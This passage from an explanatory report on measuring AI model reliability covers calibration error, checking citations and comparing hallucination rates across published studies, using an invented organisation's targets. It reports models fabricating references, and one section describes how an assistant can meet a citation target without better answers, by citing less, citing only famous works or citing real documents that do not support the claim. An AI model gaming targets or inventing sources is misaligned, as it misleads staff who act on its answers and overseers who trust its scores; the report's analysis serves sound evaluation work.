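| Resolution | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Brier score | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.178 |

ECE can't distinguish the last two columns. The Brier score ranks the constant version last, behind even the miscalibrated original.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only separation, not calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example assistant has an AUROC of 0.70 both before and after correction, and the constant version has 0.5. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for comparing confidence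 signals whose scales don't match.

A low ECE can mislead even when nobody games it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in a model that described clean images with 99% accuracy. Both signals stayed high, and ECE was low for both in most conditions, but the AUROC was 0.49 for one and 0.92 for the other. High accuracy makes a low ECE almost automatic. For example, an assistant that is right 96% of the time and always claims 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.04 and meets the target. The first line of the sheet therefore becomes a weaker test as assistants get better at routine questions.

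Relying on ECE alone can also lead to choosing the wrong confidence signal. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off in high-stakes domains, where the methods that best separated right answers from wrong ones were not the best calibrated. On one dataset in the pronoun tests by Sabir and colleagues, Falcon-3-7B had the best Brier score of six models (0.356) but an ECE of 0.161, while GPT-J-6B had the best ECE (0.076) but a Brier score of 0.432.

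### Opposite errors that cancel

Suppose the assistant gives 80% confidence to every answer, and half the questions concern annual leave and half concern computer faults. It gets 95% of the leave questions right and 65% of the computer questions. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero, yet the confidence is 15 points too low for leave questions and 15 points too high for computer questions. The absolute value in the ECE formula doesn't prevent this, because the formula first averages all answers given at the same confidence, and the opposite errors cancel out.

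*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports on a multilingual model that would meet the invented target, with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall, but had an ECE of 0.312 on those about dates and times. The study attributes part of such differences to the upward bias of ECE in small groups, and it included groups with as few as 30 requests. Thirty answers at 80% confidence would show a gap of about 0.06 by chance in a single bin, and more when spread over 15 bins. Even so, 0.312 is a very large error. Sabir and colleagues found a smaller split in Qwen2.5-7B, which had an ECE of 0.106 overall, 0.052 when it chose a male pronoun and 0.162 when it chose a female one.

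These comparisons work only for groups that someone thought to check. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups that nobody had named. They trained a small network to place questions near each other when the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction, averaged the errors in each neighbourhood, and checked the resulting regions on questions they had held back. They tested twelve language models on four benchmarks, giving 48 combinations. In some, the model was overconfident nearly everywhere. In 18 of the 48, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models. They studied base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant,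 so the figures may not carry over to commercial products.

Applying the same correction to all of an assistant's answers doesn't solve this. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied temperature scaling and a similar method, overall calibration improved, but calibration often got worse on questions where it had been good.

Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that confidence be calibrated within each of several groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses question topics such as medicine as groups. However, anyone who checks thirty departments will probably find one that looks badly calibrated by chance. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, therefore compute the range of the running total for each group, scale it down in proportion to the noise expected in a group of that size, and report the largest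 result. If a department supplies 50 of 800 questions with a similar mix of confidences, its noise is four times that of the full test, so a range of 0.20 in that department counts as 0.05. Without this scaling, the metric was mostly noise in their experiments.

### Calibration when the questions change

A calibration error describes a model on a particular set of questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for their confidence on six question sets. Here are the ECEs of two of them on three of the sets:

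| Question set | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-o3 |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Logic problems from a law school test | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Science trivia | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With a limit of 0.05, GPT-o3 passes on the first set and fails on the others, and Gemini does the reverse. (The logic set had only 86 usable questions, so its figures are rough.)

Much of the variation follows the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have found in people: overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. To isolate it, Michael and colleagues asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models' average confidence rose from 34.2% for the one-year margin to 80.5% for the 20-year margin,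 but the true probability rose much more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

The assistant's ECE can therefore change while the assistant stays the same. An assistant with this pattern becomes more overconfident if staff learn to handle easy questions themselves and bring it only the hard ones. Correcting its confidence in advance helps only if the correction carries over to the new questions, and it may do so in only one direction. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrections fitted on a set of school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder version, but corrections fitted on the harder version generally worsened calibration on the original. A target for calibration error therefore needs a date and a rule for retesting when the mix of questions shifts.

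### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Calibration is still useful. If an assistant's confidence is reliable, the organisation can let confident answers through, send the rest to a person, and know roughly how many errors remain. ECE seems to measure exactly the reliability this requires.

In the 200-answer example, suppose the organisation sends the 40 answers at 50% confidence to a reviewer and the other 160 straight to staff. The reviewer sees 28 of the 63 errors. The other 35 reach staff, an error rate of 22% among the answers they receive, instead of 31.5%. That reduction comes entirely from resolution. If every answer had the constant 68.5% confidence, the organisation could only pick 40 at random, and the error rate among the rest would stay at about 31.5%. Calibration determines whether the stated confidences correctly predict the errors that remain. Here they imply an error rate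 of 17.5% among the 160, which is more than four points too low.

The organisation can also learn the remaining error rate by grading a sample of the answers it lets through, so it doesn't strictly need calibrated confidence for a single cut-off. As *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out, recalibration can change the probabilities without changing the order of the answers, and a better Brier score does not guarantee a better review policy. Calibration is useful when the cut-off has to vary with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs €5 and always catches the error. Review is worthwhile when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds €5. That means reviewing answers below 50% confidence if a mistake would cost €10, and below 99% if it would cost €500. With calibrated confidence, the organisation can apply both rules without a separate test for each kind of question.

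How much review helps depends on the model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model for which it would work well. The model made errors on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts, but on only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about. The remaining 243 answers, which would go to review, contained 64 of the 89 errors.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical AUROCs for realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, and simulates a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. In that simulation, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5%. That leaves about 38 of every 100 answers to let through and 62 for people to check. On a harder set of biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found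 an AUROC near 0.5, at which no confidence cut-off helps.

Calling an error rate "known" also requires a method for establishing it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) distinguishes two ways of setting the cut-off. An organisation can choose the value that worked on a sample of graded answers, as that study does, but this gives no guarantee for later answers. Risk control methods choose a more cautious value and give a guarantee that holds for samples of limited size. That guarantee depends on how closely the sample matches later questions. When *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) moved cut-offs from one set of open-ended trivia questions to another, the system let no answers through, and the study concludes that graded examples from the new setting are necessary.

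The benefit is real when the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones on the organisation's own questions, a person reviews the answers the system holds back, and someone keeps grading a sample of the rest. If the invented organisation works this way, it should report the share of answers that skip review, and the error rate among them, alongside ECE. In the example, 80% of answers skip review and 22% of those are wrong. Both figures are necessary because an assistant can reach almost any error rate by letting very few answers skip review.

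If staff see the confidence percentage and nobody reviews the answers, the Brier score is the better measure to report alongside calibration error, but it also improves whenever accuracy does. An assistant that is right 96% of the time and always says 96% gets an excellent score of 0.038, even though it has no resolution. Comparing the score with that of a constant confidence equal to the assistant's accuracy corrects for this. In the 200-answer example, the assistant's score of 0.192 is 11% lower than the constant's 0.216, so its confidence is somewhat informative. A reduction of zero or less would mean that staff would do at least as well knowing only the assistant's overall accuracy.

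## Checking whether citations exist, are accurate and support the claim

The second target on the sheet is for at least 95% of citations to be verified. A reviewer can check whether the cited work exists, compare its authors, title, date and link with the official record, or read it to see whether it supports the statement that cites it. Each check takes longer than the one before. A program can do the first in seconds if a database lists the work, but reading takes far longer. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students took around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims about research papers.

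### One batch of 100 citations

Suppose the organisation takes 100 citations from its assistant's recent answers, each attached to one statement. A program finds 91 of the titles. A person searches for the other nine and finds five, including a committee report that no database lists. The remaining four are fabrications. Reviewers then check the details of the 96 real works and read them.

| Check | Citations that pass, out of 100 |
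|---|---|
| A program finds the title | 91 |
| The work exists, after a person has searched for the rest | 96 |
| The work exists and every detail is right | 72 |
| The work exists and supports the statement | 67 |
| Every detail is right and the work supports the statement | 54 |

The assistant meets the 95% target for citing sources that exist, but only if a person follows up the automatic lookup. It falls more than 20 percentage points short on getting the citation details right and on citing sources that support the claim.

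In this batch, 18 citations are correct in every detail but lead to a work that does not support the statement. Another 13 lead to a supporting work but get a detail wrong, such as the year. The 18 are probably more dangerous, because a reader who clicks the link and sees the expected title may stop checking.

The batch is invented, but published tests show gaps at least as wide.

### How often models invent references

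Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested both existence and details. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it. The models had no web search. They had to give the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, which is a permanent code, such as a DOI or a PubMed number, that leads to one particular paper. A program compared each title with four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), and people reviewed every candidate match. The 24,518 responses fell into four categories:

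| Category | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Fabricated: no index contains the title | 55.4% |
| Verifiable: the title is real and an identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match: the title is real but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Declined: the model would not supply a reference | 1.7% |

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across the models, so the average is not a reliable estimate of any particular assistant's rate. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

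Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts. When it supplied a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all responses and declined fewer than 3% of the prompts, so it fabricated less often than Opus 4.8 when it supplied a reference.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had already identified as fabricated in the published paper. For some of those passages, there may be no real paper that makes the point.

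Tests in other subjects found a similar spread. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by requesting reference lists in 40 areas of computer science, and found that 14% to 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models in four academic fields against three databases, and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate, 48.8%, so an organisation that upgrades its model should repeat the test.

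In both studies, models invented recent works more often than old ones. In Xu and colleagues' test, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure is partly due to the models' training data, which can't include papers published after training ended. All ten models in Naser's audit also fabricated more when he asked for "recent and influential" references than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones.

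When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. In his test, then, the models fabricated citations only when asked for sources. An organisation that instructs its assistant to cite something in every answer is always asking for sources, so it needs to give the assistant real documents to cite.

### Links from assistants that search the web

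Assistants with web search usually cite web pages, and the simplest way to check that a page exists is to open the link. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page, and otherwise concluded that the page had gone offline. By this test, 3% to 13% of all links had probably never existed.

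The study tested two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 113 links per query and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's produced 41 and invented 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search invented 4.8%, so a long list of sources doesn't show that each source is reliable.

Failure rates also depended on the subject. In a second test on questions written by experts, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. As with calibration error, the overall rate can be low even when the rate for a single department is high.

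A link that worked when the assistant cited it but stopped working a month later is a different fault from an invented link. Because links can break over time, the measured rate depends on when the checker runs, and the sheet should include a rule on whether an archived page counts as a pass.

### Getting the details right

Among the verifiable references in Topaz and colleagues' study, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The models typically named the correct first author and invented the others. Checking only whether references exist would have rated Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about equally, because their shares of verifiable references were 77.6% and 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of all its responses, the best result of the 26 models, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.9%.

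Models with web search can still make mistakes when citing real papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search. The models received the titles and author names for 931 real papers and had to produce full entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. They got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. A supplier could truthfully report either figure as its citation accuracy.

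If errors had fallen at random, the gap between the two figures would have been wider. With about eight graded fields per entry and the same error rate, only about a quarter of the entries would have been fully correct. Rao and Callison-Burch found that errors cluster because a model sometimes substitutes the wrong entry, which makes the authors, title and venue all wrong. In other entries, a single field was wrong.

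Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers published in 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited papers, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could look the details up. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore tested a tool, clibib, that fetches the official record from a bibliographic service. When the models revised their entries against those records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

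The invented organisation's assistant cites documents that the organisation holds, so software can copy the title, date and link from each document's own record instead of leaving the model to write them. If it does, nearly every citation will pass the checks for existence and accurate details, and the organisation would learn very little about the assistant from a target that covers only those two checks.

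The sheet also has to list which citation details count. A broken link stops a reader from checking the source, but a missing fourth author rarely matters to someone looking up the travel policy.

### False alarms from incomplete databases

A real work can be missing from a database. When Topaz and colleagues repeated their analysis accepting only PubMed identifiers, the verifiable share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%, though the references were the same. The fabrication rate stayed at 55.4% because it depended on the title search in all four indexes. An evaluator who failed every reference without a valid PubMed identifier would have rejected another 13 in every 100 responses, all of which named real papers with an identifier that worked elsewhere.

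Xu and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. Their program, CiteVerifier, checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences and flagged 2,530 for which it could find no sufficiently similar title. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for those by hand:

- 1,301 were real works;
- 490 pointed to websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources;
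- 739 were invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace.

Publishing the raw count would have overstated the number of invalid references more than threefold, but a manual review of 400 references that the program accepted found no invalid ones. This supports a low-effort way to check whether references exist, in which a program does the first pass and a person searches for everything it fails to find. Naser's results also support a second search. In a sample of 75 citations that his program had rejected, a language model with web search judged eight to be real.

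Links produce false alarms too, because many publishers block automated visitors. In Rao and colleagues' test on expert questions, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links returned the error code for refused access. An audit with a real browser found that 99.7% of such links were live. A checker that counted them as dead would find fewer than 95% of each model's links live. Rao and colleagues excluded them and describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds. But their method can also overstate these rates, because it counts a real page as invented if the page has died and the archive never saved it.

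Legitimate versions of a work can also differ. Rao and Callison-Burch accepted either the preprint or the journal article as a match, because 44.8% of the quantum computing papers they sampled existed as both, often with different dates. An organisation's policies also have drafts and superseded editions, but it may want to accept only the current one. A citation to last year's leave policy leads to a real document, but staff who rely on it could get the wrong answer.

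A check can also be too lenient. One model in Topaz and colleagues' study gave the exact title of a paper on cardiovascular disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A program that tested only whether the number matched a PubMed record would have accepted the citation. The checker has to confirm that the identifier and the title belong to the same work.

### Whether the source supports the statement

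Liu and colleagues introduced two measures of support in a 2023 study of generative search engines, which answer a query in prose with citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements that need a source}}$$

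In the invented batch, 67 of the 100 citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. If the same answers contain another 20 statements that need a source and have none, recall is 67 out of 120, or 56%. The two numerators match only because each cited statement has one citation. When a statement has several, the reviewer has to decide whether they support it together.

HalluHard tests whether citations support a model's claims by reading the cited sources. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and had a language model add two follow-up questions to each conversation. They told the models under test to cite sources for their factual claims. In every area except programming, an automated judge then checked a sample of up to five claims from each answer. It searched the web, opened the full text of the most promising results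 (including PDFs), and selected the most relevant passages. It then decided whether the reference was real and correct, and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

In one example, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA test and gave the paper's details correctly, but wrongly described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The test's questions must have answers that do not change over time, which a reader would learn only by opening the paper.

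For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 both come within about two points of a 95% target for sound references. They do worse on whether the cited source supports the claim, where GPT-5.2 passes 48% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 70%. Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models often could not open PDFs, so they described papers they had not read in full. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopaedia articles and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between them.

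With search, the total hallucination rates on research questions were 52.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.6% for Opus 4.5. These are barely higher than the rates of content failure alone, so nearly every claim with a bad reference also failed on content. An organisation that can't run every check on a large batch would therefore learn more by reading the sources for a small sample than by looking up titles for a large one.

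Across all four subjects, the best result was 30.2%, from Opus 4.5 with search. That average combines a share of whole responses for programming with shares of claims for the other three subjects. The benchmark dates from February 2026 and covers models released up to then, so current models may well do better. Its questions concentrate on specialised knowledge, and an assistant that cites short internal policies has an easier task.

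The judge also makes mistakes. On the claims the two graduate students labelled, it agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so even careful people sometimes differ on whether a source supports a claim. An older method that reads only search-result snippets agreed with the students 81.8% of the time, which is a good reason to require the full text.

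HalluHard measures something closer to citation precision than to recall, because its judge extracts only claims that come with a reference. It would not penalise an assistant for leaving a doubtful statement uncited.

### Automated citation checkers

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a system that checks the reference list of a paper in five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model reads the PDF and splits each reference into title, authors, venue, and link or identifier.
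2. **Memory.** The system compares the reference with those it has already verified and accepts it at once if the match is close enough.
3. **Web search.** If there is no match, the system searches Google and collects evidence from the top results.
4. **Judgement.** A language model compares each field with the evidence. The reference passes only if every field is consistent, with some tolerance for the format of names and for differences between a preprint and the published version.
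5. **Scholarly search.** If the reference fails, the system fetches the official record from sources such as Google Scholar or the publisher, and the model judges again. A reference that fails a second time gets the label "fake".

The memory step saves money but could let errors through, since a reference with one altered word in its title may look very similar to a genuine one. The label "fake" is also misleading because it covers real papers with a wrong author as well as invented ones. CiteAudit checks a reference's existence and details together, but not whether the source supports a statement.

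Shi and colleagues tested it on 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts, and compared it with general-purpose models and GPTZero, a commercial checker:

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 95% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 86% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 52% | 55.9% |
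| GPTZero | 72% | 53% | 55.7% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 14% of the references were faulty. A program that accepted every reference would be 86% accurate, better than every checker in the table except CiteAudit.

The study also included an artificial test set, for which Shi and colleagues deliberately altered correct references. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the 3,586 correct references in that set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 correct ones in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, but for this model they clearly aren't. A buyer should ask for a checker's results on references as messy as the buyer's own.

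CiteAudit far outperformed the alternatives on this test, which its own developers assembled, but it still rejected about 5% of the correct references. If that rate held for the staff assistant's citations, an assistant that made no citation errors would score about 95% and might miss the target only because of the checker's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues got much worse results from language models as checkers. They gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search switched on, and asked whether each was valid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than guessing, and it reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

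Scores this far below chance are odd. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified 12 of the valid references and 15 of the invalid ones, but a model that could not tell them apart should have done better on at least one group. Unusable replies or an unusually deceptive set of references may have contributed to the low scores, so 38% is weak evidence of how well a model would check ordinary citations.

Newer models seem to be better at checking references. Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of valid and invalid references, so the fair comparison is the average of the first two columns in the table above, which is about 65% for GPT-5.2, 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95% for CiteAudit. The two studies used different references and prompts, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models did not reliably carry out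 a search even when told to. CiteAudit probably does better largely because its search steps are compulsory and leave a record that a person can inspect.

Naser tried two methods that need no database. A cited work was real 95.6% of the time when at least three of his ten models cited it, and 88.9% of the time when one model repeated the citation in at least two runs of the same prompt. He also trained a classifier only on the text of the references, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on models that were not in its training data. These methods are useful for deciding which citations to examine first, but they are too inaccurate to check whether a system meets a 95% target. Agreement between models also favours works that appear often in the training data of all of them.

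### Meeting the target without better answers

An assistant can reach a 95% target without improving its answers, most simply by citing less. Suppose the developer of the staff assistant limits it to its 40 highest-confidence citations, and 38 of them support their statements. Citation precision rises from 67% to 95%, so the assistant meets the target even on the support check. But recall falls from 56% to 32%, because 82 of the 120 statements that need a source now lack full support.

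In published tests, lower error rates have also coincided with fewer citations, though nobody there was trying to meet a target. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest fabrication rates in Naser's audit. They produced about 3,300 to 3,600 citations each, while the other eight models produced 6,800 to 9,000 from the same prompts. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth to test their own links and replace bad ones, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question in that experiment, compared with 46 in the earlier test on the full set of questions. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the tool may not explain the whole drop in the number of links, but an organisation that saw only the dead-link rate would not know that the number had changed.

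To prevent this, the target needs a minimum for citation recall as well as for precision. Evaluators should also report how many questions the assistant declined to answer, since a refusal contains no statements and affects neither rate.

An assistant can also raise its score by citing only famous works. In Xu and colleagues' repeated runs, the citations that recurred most often were to well-known papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used image analysis method. In Naser's audit, the real works cited by the two small GPT-5 models had a median of over 1,000 citations each, compared with 359 to 743 for the other models. A famous paper is easier to cite correctly from memory, but it may be too general or too old for the question. Similarly, the staff assistant could cite the employee handbook for everything, including matters that a recent policy covers in more detail.

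The organisation can guard against this by fixing the set of test questions as part of the target. If the sample comes from real staff questions, it will include some that only a new or obscure document can answer. The organisation should report results for those separately, since Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that the system will do worst on them. It should also tell reviewers to fail a citation to a general document that does not contain the specific point.

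The third method is to cite real works that don't support the text, which no check of existence and details can catch. An assistant connected to a document store can do this without inventing anything, by retrieving a document on roughly the right topic and citing it for a claim that the model supplied from memory. urlhealth can't catch it either, because it can confirm that a replacement link works but not that the page contains the claim.

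Only reading the source shows whether it supports the claim. The target should therefore require each citation to identify a passage, which makes checking faster, and should specify how to count a passage that supports only part of a sentence. For example, "managers approve travel claims within ten days" contains at least two statements, and a policy may confirm that managers approve the claims but not mention the ten days. Counting partial support as a failure is safer for anything that staff will act on.

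With these conditions, the second line of the sheet would become something like this:

- The sample is a random selection of answers to real staff questions, with results for documents less than a year old shown separately.
- At least 95% of citations lead to an existing, current document, with the right title, date and link, and to a passage that supports the whole statement.
- A person confirms every failure that a program reports on existence or details.
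- The share of statements needing a source that have full support also meets a stated minimum, and the number of declined questions appears beside it.

By this measure, the assistant in the example scores at most 54% on the second condition, compared with 96% for existence alone.

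## Measuring hallucination rates on test questions

The third line of the target sheet counts only the hallucinations that users notice and report. To measure how often the assistant is wrong, the organisation has to ask it questions with known answers and grade the replies. Suppliers and journalists call the result a "hallucination rate", but they use that term for several different fractions.

### Four rates from one test

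Suppose the organisation asks 200 questions. The assistant answers 150 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and says it doesn't know the answer to the other 30. An answer counts as incorrect if it contains at least one false claim. The 170 answers contain 850 claims, of which 25 are false.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all claims | 25 / 850 | 2.9% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 20 / 200 | 10% |
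| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 20 / 170 | 11.8% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 20 / 50 | 40% |

All four describe the same 25 mistakes. A supplier could advertise 2.9%, a critic could publish 40%, and both would be telling the truth.

The third rate is probably the most useful to staff, because it is the chance that an answer they receive is wrong. As with citations, the share of unanswered questions (15%) should appear beside it. The fourth rate measures how often the assistant, when it can't give the right answer, gives a wrong one instead of replying "I don't know".

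### AA-Omniscience and the 86% hallucination rate

Many of the hallucination rates people now quote are of the fourth kind, because they come from a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or tools. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

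A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The test reports three figures:

- accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly;
- the hallucination rate, which divides the incorrect answers by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions;
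- a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

*GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (The Decoder, April 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 therefore gave a wrong answer to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. The net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page confirms this, since it equals 57 minus 37.

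The same arithmetic works for other models, since any two of the three figures determine the third. In the table below, a tilde marks a value calculated from the firm's published, rounded figures. The older models were tested on the original version of the test and the newer ones on version 1.1, from October 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
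|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | original | 57% | 86% | ~37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | original | ~46% | 36% | ~20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 1.1 | 79% | ~57% | ~12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 1.1 | ~65% | 50% | ~17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | ~5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | ~2% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives the figures for Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy and net score, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives those for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it leaves far fewer questions without a correct answer. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).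 Its accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's, so between about 12% and 21% of its replies must be wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% and GPT-5.5's 86% are not comparable, because the test changed in between. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones. These changes lowered most models' net scores. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before replying, also affects the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

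Press reports can easily leave out how a hallucination rate was measured. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that the model was "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions", and did not mention the effort setting. The 4.2% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss also implied that the model answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, so it answered at most about 2.3% of them wrongly.

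#### What the rate rewards

A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines to answer most of the others. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, far below GPT-5.5's 86%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so more than half of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.5. Someone who acted on every answer would have done better with GPT-5.5, despite its higher hallucination rate.

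The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to some of the questions on which it now abstains, amounting to 1% of all questions. It would still be wrong on 12% of all questions, but the share it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, accuracy makes up 10% of the firm's overall ranking score and the inverse of the hallucination rate makes up 5%. The change would therefore add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, lowering the model's overall score by about 0.04 points.

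An organisation that wants to know whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer can reasonably use this rate to compare models with similar accuracy. The rate is a poor choice for a target because learning more could raise an assistant's rate above the target.

### Counting false claims or faulty answers

Staff questions often need several sentences, and an answer with one false claim among ten may be mostly useful or entirely misleading. If each of an answer's k claims is false with probability q, and the errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one is

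$$1-(1-q)^k$$

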